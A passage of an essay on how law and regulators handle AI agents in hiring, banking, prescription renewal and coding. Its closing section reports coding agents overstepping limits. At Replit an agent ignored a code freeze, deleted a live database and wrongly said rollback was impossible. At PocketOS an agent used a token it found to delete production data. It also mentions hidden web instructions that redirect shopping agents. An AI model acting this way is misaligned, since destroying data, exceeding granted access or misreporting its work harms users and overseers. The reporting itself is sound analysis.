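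Contracts would have to change too. Workday's contracts stop it from looking at applicants' confidential data without a court order. This protects applicants' privacy but also prevents Workday from checking how its product treats them. A better contract would allow the vendor to use limited data for bias testing, require the employer to report results by group, and specify who may change a cut-off score.

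Employers would remain liable under the agent theory, which adds the vendor as a second defendant. Lin relied on the principle that an employer can't escape discrimination law by delegating hiring. Since October 2026, Connecticut has also barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to Mills. The EEOC has never brought an AI hiring case of its own, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), so private lawsuits matter more here.

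### Control and testing

The main objection to vendor liability is that vendors can't control how customers set up the product. One employer may ignore the AI's scores, while another interviews only people rated "strong". Constellation Research, an industry analyst, sides with Workday, arguing that the employer is "ultimately in charge". If a vendor has to pay for its customers' choices, it may remove useful options or raise prices for careful employers to cover the mistakes of careless ones.

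The reply is that an employer often can't detect a biased tool. Suppose the software rates 30% of younger applicants "strong" but only 27% of equally qualified older ones. An employer with 100 of each would expect 30 and 27 "strong" ratings, a gap that could easily be chance. Across a million applicants, half of them older, the gap would be 15,000 people. Only the vendor could assemble those numbers and then correct the model for every customer at once.

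Under Lin's rulings, Workday isn't liable under the agent theory for filters that an employer chose alone, which answers part of the objection. She also thought that different results at different employers need not defeat a joint case, just as a national company can have a discriminatory promotion policy that does little harm in some regions. That comparison works if one model scores everyone in roughly the same way, but less well if the tool learns from each employer's existing staff, as Mobley alleges one of Workday's tools does, because the bias might then come mostly from the employer.

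It seems fair to make the vendor answer for how its model scores people and the employer for what it does with the scores. Responsibility for a cut-off is harder to assign. If an employer interviews only "strong" candidates, its rule turns a three-point gap in ratings into lost interviews, but it may have set that rule without knowing about the gap. The vendor could warn the employer if it has tested the product and can see which cut-offs its customers use.

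## Agents that move money: financial regulators in Britain and the United States

Financial regulators start with a company that already has a licence and a supervisor. A bank owes its customers the same duties whether a clerk, a script or an AI agent makes a payment, so nobody has to classify the software first. In *Mobley*, by contrast, the two sides have spent more than three years arguing over whether a software vendor shares its customers' legal responsibility. The financial regulators' approach also covers actions that other laws miss. In finance, the EU's list of high-risk uses includes judging creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not transferring a customer's savings, so an agent that sends them to the wrong account falls outside it.

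### What the FCA expects of firms

For at least a year, British banks have been preparing to offer agents to the public. Reuters reported in *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) that NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were working on plans for retail trials with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers. Such an agent might transfer idle cash to a higher-interest account or adjust a customer's investments when markets move.

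On 24 November 2026 the FCA set out its expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) creates no special class for agents. The regulator applies duties that firms already have. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that it worries most about agents that go beyond giving information and start moving money, arranging loans or making investment decisions at speed and scale. A firm should be able to show that it understands:

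- how much the agent can do on its own;
- what risks that creates;
- which controls would manage those risks, both in real time and under stress.

A bank with a savings agent would need to know how much money the agent can move without asking, and what would happen if interest rates jumped and thousands of customers' agents acted within minutes. A written policy probably wouldn't satisfy the FCA if nobody at the bank could stop the transfers.

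The main existing duty, the Consumer Duty, requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support their financial goals. If the savings agent locks a customer's spare cash into a one-year account a week before the rent is due, the harm is easy to foresee. The FCA holds the firm responsible whether it built the agent or bought it.

The FCA also wants firms to prepare for customers who use their own agents. A bank has to work out how to tell when it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has agreed to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help. It should also consider whether to accept payments from agents, and what it might owe if it does. According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), the FCA's separate advice to consumers says they can either approve each of an agent's payments or let it work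 within limits set in advance.

These expectations don't specify how many tests a bank should run or what error rate is acceptable. The FCA prefers this approach because detailed rules for a fast-moving technology may soon be out of date, but it makes it harder for a bank to know whether it has done enough. TheCityUK, which represents financial firms, reported that its members wanted targeted clarity on how existing rules apply to AI. The FCA has partly met that request with *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of examples that it updated on 1 December.

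### When a technology company needs a licence

A company whose agent carries out a regulated activity, such as providing payment services, arranging credit or giving financial advice, may need FCA authorisation, which is in effect a licence, even if it calls itself a technology company. Albu notes that Parliament decides which activities need authorisation. The FCA can't waive the requirement for a product it likes, but it can take action against a company that offers regulated services without authorisation.

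Whether an agent needs a licence depends on what it does, so the answer can change after release. An assistant that explains the difference between two savings accounts may not need one. If an update lets it open the better account and transfer the money, it probably does. In the EU, a vendor can keep a general-purpose agent out of the high-risk class by consistently excluding high-risk uses from its materials. In Britain, the FCA wants AI companies to state clearly the limits of the financial information their models give, but it also expects safeguards in the product to back up the disclaimer.

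Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) quotes the FCA's warning that AI could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity". Customers may not notice when an agent crosses this boundary. The same chat window might compare loans one day and take one out the next, with different legal protection each time.

### Senior managers and the Mills Review

Under Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, individual senior managers at a bank also answer to the regulator, each for particular parts of the business. Reed and colleagues explain that a firm must report breaches of the conduct rules for senior managers, and that the FCA can penalise the person as well as the firm. A manager's liability for something that goes wrong depends on whether they took reasonable steps to prevent it.

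The evidence of control that the FCA wants from a firm using an agent is also the manager's best defence. A manager who can show tests, spending limits and a working off switch has a good answer if the agent makes a strange payment. It is harder to know what steps were reasonable if neither the manager nor the vendor could have predicted what the agent did.

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to examine how AI could change retail finance, including what happens when firms and consumers delegate decisions to it. The Mills Review found a "potential gap" between the results of decisions made through AI and the regulator's ability to identify who was responsible in practice. It also questioned whether the responsible people could exercise meaningful control.

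Even so, the Mills review did not recommend AI-specific regulation or wholesale reform, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026). Reed and colleagues read the review as leaving open whether a firm could use an agent's autonomy as a defence. The FCA's November expectations, published after their paper, leave responsibility with the firm and its senior managers, which makes that defence look weak.

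Reed and colleagues think the standard is softer in practice than it sounds. In theory, a firm must achieve the right outcome, and the reason for a failure does not matter. But regulators often treat firms that followed their guidance more leniently, and no system of controls prevents every mistake. The standard is therefore closer to a duty of due diligence, which is stricter than reasonable care but some way short of an absolute guarantee.

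### Model risk guidance in the United States

American bank regulators have a detailed method, called model risk management, for checking the software behind a bank's decisions, but in April 2026 they left agents out of it. A "model" here uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, such as how many borrowers will default. The risk is that the bank loses money or makes bad decisions because the model is wrong or misused.

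The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced guidance from 2011, describes validation, in which a bank checks whether a model works as expected. For example, staff might compare the defaults a model predicted with the loans that actually went bad. Banks usually validate a model before first using it, and they keep monitoring it afterwards. According to the guidance, banks also commonly keep an inventory of the models they use or are developing, detailed enough to show the risk from each one and from all of them together. The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", which is criticism from experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get it changed.

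A bank could apply these practices to an agent that pays invoices by running it on thousands of old invoices and counting the wrong payments. The bank could also record the agent's tools and spending limits, and let someone outside the project block the agent's release. If a vendor won't share its code or data, the guidance suggests that the bank study the product's design and performance and keep comparing its results with what happened.

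But a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers a traditional model that scores payments for fraud, but not an agent that reads the score and freezes someone's account, even though the freeze is what harms the customer.

The exclusion has a limited effect. Under the same footnote, banks should use their ordinary risk management to choose controls for tools outside the guidance. Even for traditional models, the guidance isn't binding, and it is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) attributes this flexibility partly to feedback that examiners had applied the 2011 version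 too rigidly, especially at small banks.

Commentators disagree about whether novelty is a good reason to exclude agents. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* defends the footnote, arguing that the technology is changing too fast for a fixed framework, and stresses that banks' other obligations still apply. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out that bankers now have to resolve many of the difficult questions themselves. The speed of change explains why the regulators didn't prescribe particular tests, but it doesn't really explain why they excluded agents from principles as general as keeping an inventory, which wouldn't go out of date as the technology changed.

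The agencies planned to return to the subject. The OCC, which regulates national banks, issued the guidance in April with the bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The bulletin also announced that the agencies would ask for information on how banks use AI, including agents.

Supervisors have since started to fill the gap. In *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, Pape (2026) reports that the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners in September. By early November, the OCC (2026) had written a framework to help its examiners evaluate advanced AI and agents, including those that handle payments. The framework covers human controls, testing, vendor risk, independent challenge and "model risk management extensions".

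The OCC's framework subjects agents to much the same kind of checks that the April guidance had excluded them from. State attorneys general want Congress to act too, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

### A £900 payment to the wrong merchant

The hardest cases for financial regulators may be those where the agent belongs to the customer rather than the bank. For example, a British customer might ask a shopping agent to buy a laptop from a particular retailer for no more than £1,000, but the agent pays £900 to a different merchant.

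An agent could pay by card or by bank transfer. According to Freshfields, card networks are introducing single-purpose tokens that replace the customer's card details and can carry spending limits. Open banking, which lets outside companies connect to a customer's account, allows an agent to start a bank transfer directly.

#### Who authorised it?

Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a British security think tank, explains that the payer can consent in advance instead of approving each payment. If a purchase is disputed, the bank will therefore argue that the customer authorised the agent to spend up to £1,000, and the customer will reply that this consent covered only one retailer.

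The customer's case depends largely on where they set the limit. If the bank had agreed to accept payments only to the named retailer, the customer has a strong case that this payment was unauthorised. If the customer only typed the retailer's name into a chat with the agent, the bank may never have seen the limit. American banks have the same difficulty. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may know what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

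UK payment rules often require customers to prove their identity in two ways, for example with a password and a code sent to their phone. The law firm Pinsent Masons considers these checks a poor fit for agents that make several payments on someone's behalf. The checks were designed to show that the right person was present, but an agent is useful mainly because it can act without that person there.

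#### Who refunds it?

If the payment was unauthorised, the bank must refund it promptly. If it was authorised, the customer may still be reimbursed. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse many victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. The rules define this as deceiving or manipulating "a consumer", and RUSI notes that they don't specify what happens when the fraudster deceives software instead.

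| What happened to the £900 | Likely route to a refund | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent broke a limit that the bank had on file** | The bank, as an unauthorised payment | Proving what the limit covered |
| **The agent misread the request and paid an honest shop** | The shop, or a claim against the agent's vendor | Nobody committed fraud, and the bank may show that the customer consented |
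| **A fake shop fooled the agent, which sent a bank transfer** | Possibly the bank, under the fraud rules | The fraudster deceived software, not a person |
| **A fake shop fooled the customer, who told the agent to pay it** | The bank, under the fraud rules | Whether the rules treat the agent's transfer as the customer's |

The last two rows are hard to justify as policy. The fraudster, the website and the loss could be identical, but the customer's protection might depend on whether a person or a program looked at the page. This scenario is plausible. After the shoe brand Russell & Bromley went into administration, fraudsters set up copies of its website, and RUSI cites a report that ChatGPT included some of them in its shopping answers.

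An honest mistake is usually easier to fix. British shoppers can generally cancel an online order for goods within 14 days of delivery, so the customer could return the wrong laptop. This right doesn't help much if the agent booked a non-refundable flight. The agent itself can't pay for its mistakes. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) makes the same point about US law.

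#### Which records settle it?

To decide the dispute, someone would need to see:

- the customer's instruction, with any limits;
- the permission that the bank or card network had on file;
- the agent's log of the pages it read and why it chose that merchant;
- the bank's record of the amount, the recipient and the security checks.

The agent's vendor probably holds the first and third of these, and the bank holds the fourth. The log matters most if a fraudster hid instructions for the agent on a web page, because the customer would not have seen them. The Mills Review recommended that regulators and consumers be able to understand what an agent did, "on what authority, and with what result".

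Missing records can cause a bank to lose a dispute when a customer denies authorising a payment. The 2017 Regulations require the bank to prove that it authenticated and recorded the payment correctly, and even that may not prove that the customer authorised it. A bank that expects to lose such disputes has good reason to refuse agents it doesn't know. Some payment systems already plan to admit only registered agents, according to Freshfields. This would improve the records, but it could also let banks and card networks decide which companies' agents people may use.

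The case would be simpler if the bank had supplied the agent. The bank would then hold most of the records, owe the customer obligations under the Consumer Duty and have no outside vendor to blame. An outside vendor that starts payments for customers may need its own licence, which would give the customer a second regulated firm to complain to.

### Do the existing rules suffice?

The FCA states on its website that it doesn't plan extra regulations for AI and will rely on existing frameworks. The industry mostly agrees. UK Finance (2025), the banks' trade association, warned against adding rules or guidance before regulators understand the technology well enough to prevent harm without blocking useful products. Rules about outcomes are also harder to avoid than rules that list technologies, because a bank can't escape them by renaming its software.

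Payments are a partial exception, even for the FCA. It and the Treasury are considering whether payment rules need to change for agents, according to Linklaters' *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins*. In October the FCA also announced plans for a framework on agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). The £900 dispute shows why, since existing law gives the customer somebody to complain to but doesn't make clear who should win.

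#### Technology that firms can't inspect

Reed and colleagues object more generally that a bank must answer for its agent, even though the model developer and the vendor may keep what they know about the agent confidential. Holding the bank responsible gives it a strong reason to prevent harm, but may not give it the means to do so.

Banks can bargain for some of those means. FCA rules on outsourcing already require a firm to make sure that an important supplier reports problems, cooperates with the regulator and gives access to relevant data and premises. Cloud companies responded by offering special contract terms to financial firms. Reed and colleagues expect AI companies to resist similar promises about agents, because the main risk is behaviour that the supplier can't predict. Even full access might not help much, because an auditor can visit a data centre and read every log without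 learning why a model chose the wrong merchant.

Regulators can also supervise the suppliers directly. Under Britain's Critical Third Parties regime, the Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The supplier must then assess itself every year and take part in tests and incident exercises. In July 2026 Reed and colleagues expected the first designations of major AI providers by the end of the year. Designation would help more if a model that many banks rely on stopped working than if it kept running and paid the wrong people, because the regime is mainly about disruption.

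Responsibility can also discourage a firm from looking for problems. A firm that monitors little can plead ignorance of a fault, because it lacks the evidence of knowledge that careful monitoring produces. Reed and colleagues therefore expect firms to prefer not to know about a fault when they would find out too late to prevent the harm. The FCA's demand for evidence of control counters this incentive, since a senior manager who never looked would struggle to show that they took reasonable steps. The demand will work only if the FCA treats a firm that finds and reports a fault better than one that never checked.

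#### Many agents that react alike

Rules for individual firms are weakest when each firm behaves sensibly but the combined result is harmful. Agents that run on similar models and learned from overlapping data may choose the same strategy without any coordination. Reed and colleagues warn that this could lead agents to herd faster and more strongly than human investors do.

If a false rumour spread that a medium-sized bank was in trouble, savings agents at ten other firms could read it within seconds and move their customers' money elsewhere. Together, these transfers could cause the bank to fail, even if each one looked prudent and each firm could show that its agent had stayed within its limits and protected its customer.

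Reed and colleagues base this warning on how the models work, not on a recorded case. Differences in agents' instructions could slow such a run, and banks can delay or cap transfers. Even so, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) describes growing efforts by banking regulators to contain the broader risks from AI.

Under the US model guidance, each bank should consider whether its models share assumptions or data that could make several fail at once. But the guidance excludes agents, and a bank can check only its own models this way. A British parliamentary committee has recommended AI-specific stress tests by the end of 2026, and the Mills Review calls for the FCA to use AI to watch for patterns across firms. A bank can test how its own agents would respond to the rumour, but only a supervisor with data from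 many firms could find out whether agents at different firms would all respond in the same way.

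## Agents that prescribe: Utah's renewal pilot and the FDA's line for medical software

In the United States, the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, while the states license the people who practise medicine. An agent that renews prescriptions is software that does part of a doctor's job, so it isn't obvious who should supervise it, whereas a British bank that starts offering customers an agent already has a licence and a supervisor. Utah is testing a prescription-renewal agent made by the health company Doctronic, under an agreement the state announced in January 2026.

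### When medical software is a device

Congress narrowed the legal definition of a medical device in 2016. Software for running a clinic's office, such as billing and appointment scheduling, now falls outside it. So does some software that helps clinicians make decisions, which is the subject of the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Decision software escapes the definition only if it meets four conditions:

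1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or advises a health care professional.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for its advice, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

A program that warns a doctor about a harmful drug interaction and shows the evidence can meet all four criteria. It fails the third if it warns patients directly.

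The FDA relaxed its reading of these conditions on 6 January 2026. Its 2022 guidance required software to offer more than one option, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Now the agency won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency doesn't define "clinically appropriate", as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out. In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the law firm Covington thinks the overall approach has stayed the same.

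A human reviewer can therefore change how a product is classified under American device law, though the European Commission says a reviewer cannot do so under the AI Act. An agent that recommends a renewal to a doctor and gives its reasons might not be a device. If the same agent sends the renewal straight to a pharmacy, it fails the third and fourth conditions because no professional receives its advice.

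Doctronic's agent doesn't seem to fit the exclusion for office software, because it screens patients for side effects and drug interactions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) also presents the pilot as the first to let AI "legally participate in medical decision-making". Doctronic might still prefer the exclusion, since its proposal to Utah describes renewals as "repetitive administrative tasks".

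Doctronic's executives consider the agent to be part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Utah can't waive federal law, so the FDA could still intervene later.

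### What Utah waived

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it suspend state rules temporarily for AI pilots. The agency that regulates the industry must also sign the agreement, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is titled a draft, but all three parties signed it in October 2025.

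The Division agreed that for 12 months it would not treat the agent's renewals as unlicensed practice. It also won't discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the agent approved. Patients keep their right to sue, and Doctronic must protect the state from any claims.

To renew a prescription for blood pressure pills, for example, a patient proves their identity and photographs the bottle. The agent checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and whether the pills are working. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or pass the case to a doctor, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose.

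The original list had 192 drugs, including statins, antidepressants, birth control and diabetes tablets. Doctronic left out controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. It also removed several riskier drugs before launch, on the advice of clinical experts who reviewed the list with the state. The exclusion for laboratory monitoring is not strict. The list includes metformin, a diabetes drug, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that kidney tests are relevant to it.

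### Review in three phases

| Phase | Patients | What a doctor reviews |
|---|---|---|
| **One** | The first 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| **Two** | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| **Three** | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the agent, but not the score the agent needs to reach the next phase. The state has said only that the agent must show "consistent safety" first. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in phase two, far less than the agreement requires.

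### What Doctronic must do

A company that sells a clinic software for tracking expiring prescriptions would normally owe it a working product, security and privacy. Doctronic has to do much more:

- get the state's permission in advance, and renew only the drugs on the list;
- provide licensed doctors to review the agent's decisions and take over difficult cases;
- tell patients that they are dealing with AI, how to complain to the state and how to ask for a human doctor;
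- label the agent's renewals so that pharmacists can question them;
- log every decision point;
- report each month on approvals, refusals, complaints and doctors' agreement with the agent, along with any harm it learns of;
- stop relying on the waiver if the state ends the agreement, which it can do at any time and for any reason.

The agreement requires Doctronic to have adequate financial resources but has no clause on insurance. The company says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for AI, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026).

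Doctronic's terms of service also weakened its responsibility to patients by declaring that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capping damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the state proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals. Its later presentation to the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, listed updated terms among the pilot's improvements.

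### How accurate is the agent?

Before launch, the main evidence was a study by Doctronic's team, including both founders, that compared the company's AI with doctors in 500 urgent-care video appointments. The AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of cases, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. Utah officials have cited the higher figure, and critics reply that the study wasn't peer-reviewed, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). A bigger problem is that the study tested a different task from renewing prescriptions. Success at choosing a treatment for a sore throat is little evidence that the AI can judge whether someone should stay on a heart drug they have taken for six years.

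The state published better evidence in May, from the pilot's first five months. For every 100 requests, the results work out roughly as follows:

- The agent recommended renewal in 72. The first doctor agreed in about 66 of these and wanted more information in the other six or so.
- The agent passed 28 to a doctor. Doctors thought it was right to do so in about 19 and overly cautious in about nine.

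A second doctor then reviewed the cases where the first had wanted more information. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two doctors thought renewal was appropriate. This method favors the agent, because the second review could only raise the rate of agreement. A fairer test would also have second doctors review a sample of the renewals that the first had approved.

The doctors worked for Doctronic and relied on information the agent had gathered. If the agent failed to ask about a symptom, they might not have known to ask either. Still, the state says that doctors agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with each other, and that the disagreements generally involved mild risks. The state has also started an independent evaluation.

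About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. A doctor had checked every renewal, so this is reassuring only about the agent and a doctor working together. The numbers are also small. Even if none of the 1,000 patients in phase two came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about one in 330.

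### Where the pilot stands

Doctronic was still in phase one in August, a month after its executives said they expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. Phase two does not appear to have been announced by early December. The original 12 months ended in late October. The agreement allows one extension of up to a year, but the state does not appear to have said publicly whether it granted one.

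So, as far as the public record shows, the agent has not yet started renewing prescriptions without a doctor deciding each one. Utah's wider programme has meanwhile grown. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reports pilots with three other companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and the involvement of two large health systems.

### A medical licence for software

Utah's phases resemble a medical residency, in which new doctors see patients under supervision and get more independence as senior doctors gain confidence in them. Under a similar long-term model the state is considering, the FDA would evaluate an AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency" and the licensing division would discipline the system afterwards.

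This model is attractive because it grants permission for a named task. Doctronic's agent may renew a patient's cholesterol drug but not start a patient on one, even if it could do so well. An evaluator can test a narrow task more easily than general medical competence, and the state can withdraw permission for one drug without ending the pilot.

The comparison has limits. A resident has already passed standard examinations, while Doctronic's agent started with a study of urgent care. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, wants AI prescribing to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors, though he doesn't oppose it, according to ABC News. Unlike a doctor, an agent can also change overnight after it is licensed, because the vendor can replace its model. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello,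 a health law professor at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an approved tool without the same scrutiny. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable drugs. A licence for software would need to specify the version as well as the task, and require new tests after major changes.

### Objections from doctors and security testers

Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical board, who had learned of the pilot only after it was live, asked in April for its immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each renewal requires a clinical judgement about doses, side effects and new interactions, and that without one, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

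The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that doctors were reviewing every renewal and that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. Doctronic also pointed to defined safeguards and physicians' continued involvement. These are good reasons not to stop phase one, but they don't answer the board's objection to phase three, when most renewals would reach patients without a doctor's review. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

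Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group that backed the board, doubts that even the early reviews will stay meaningful, because busy professionals face pressure to approve an AI's output quickly. The pilot's disagreement rate suggests that its doctors were not approving everything, but that could change as they get used to an agent that is usually right.

Critics also objected that the agent might not see a patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows what pharmacies dispensed, but not a recent kidney test or a doctor's note about stopping a drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepted that this information matters most in chronic illness, which is what the pilot covers. But it argued that many ordinary renewals also happen without full records, for example when a covering doctor works through a queue of requests.

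The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain the record or give the patient a free video appointment. It recommended a weaker rule, under which the company must offer both but can still serve patients who decline. Its main concern was access, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The office seems to have overstated how much the stricter rule would limit access, because patients without a record could have taken the free appointment.

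The state proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the drug list and asking patients on blood thinners about bleeding before every renewal. It confirmed in its presentation to the board that one drug has come off the list.

Outside security testers found that the system may be vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. The state replied that safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent the agent from dispensing controlled substances. The reply addresses the risk of someone tricking the agent into supplying opioids better than the risk of manipulation in general, since an attacker isn't a typical user. Doctors' review also provides some protection now, but less of it will remain in phase three.

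### Patients who go without medicine

Refusing to allow such agents can also harm patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites estimates that link about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Someone who can't get an appointment for three weeks may skip blood pressure pills and risk a stroke. An agent could renew the prescription in minutes, at night and in the patient's own language.

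An agent could prevent only some of those deaths. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting a prescription, a figure that includes people who can't afford their medicine. Patients can also book a video appointment with a doctor through Doctronic for $39, and Utah pharmacists can dispense an emergency refill of many drugs without a doctor's approval.

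Easier renewals may also mean that doctors see patients less often. Mello (2026) notes in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups. A patient who renews online may miss an appointment at which a doctor would have found another health problem.

The state doesn't yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it planned to measure most of them in later phases. Doctronic's patients chose to use the agent, so they may differ from other patients, which could distort a comparison. A better test would be to offer the agent to a random half of the patients whose prescriptions are about to expire, then compare how many days each group goes without medicine and how many check-ups each group misses.

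## Coding agents with access to live systems

Coding agents write and test programs, and many can also run commands in production, the live systems that a company's customers use. They can do a lot of damage without any attacker's help, such as deleting every record a business holds. The law treats them as productivity software, and a company can sell one without the kind of permission Doctronic needed from Utah before its agent could renew a prescription for blood pressure pills.

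### Replit, July 2025

Replit lets people describe a program in ordinary language and have an agent write and run it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was testing it. He had imposed a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to the live system. According to SFist (2025), the agent also had instructions to "always show all proposed changes before implementing."

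The agent ran commands anyway and deleted the live database. Fortune (2025) reports that this wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, would not work. But Lemkin recovered the data manually, and The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that covered database changes. The lasting loss was small, but a more trusting user might have given up on data that still existed.

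Much of the press coverage focused on the agent's statement that it had "panicked". That statement is weak evidence of the cause, because the agent had just been wrong about the rollback. The design fault is easier to see, since the freeze was only an instruction and the agent could still change the production database while it was in force.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. The company began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode that lets the agent plan but not act. Separating the databases is probably the most useful change because it still works when the agent ignores an instruction.

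### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026 it was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, which was running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder described what happened next in a long public post (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*):

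1. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that some login credentials didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.
2. It looked for a token, which is a digital key to Railway's systems, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage its web addresses.
3. The token gave access to the whole account, so it also worked for deletions.
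4. The agent sent a single command, and Railway's system deleted the volume at once. The volume held the production database.

The deletion took nine seconds and seemed to destroy the backups too. The next day, a Saturday, rental firms had no record of the drivers who arrived to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

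More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the rest of the data. It later recovered it, and Tom's Hardware reported that PocketOS had its data back. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account, the company had separate disaster backups. The deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

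#### Whose mistake was it?

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault") that many people online blamed Crane. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* likewise stresses that PocketOS let the agent work with production-level access. Crane replies that nobody at PocketOS knew the token could delete anything.

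The two companies disagree about that token. Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab answered that customers could limit a token to one workspace or project, but conceded that Railway didn't make it obvious which kind to choose. Even these narrower tokens seem to restrict which workspace or project a token works in more than which actions it allows. So a token created to manage the production site's web address might still have been able to delete its database.

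All three companies seem to have made mistakes. PocketOS left a powerful key where the agent could read it and had no recent backup outside Railway, although Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Railway already delayed deletions by 48 hours when a person requested them on its website, but not when a program sent the same command. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive actions, but they didn't stop the agent.

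Cursor also relied partly on written rules. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it quoted a rule against destructive "git commands", which manage versions of code. The command that deleted the volume was a different kind, so the rule may not have covered it, and a longer list would still have missed something.

### Amazon's "user error"

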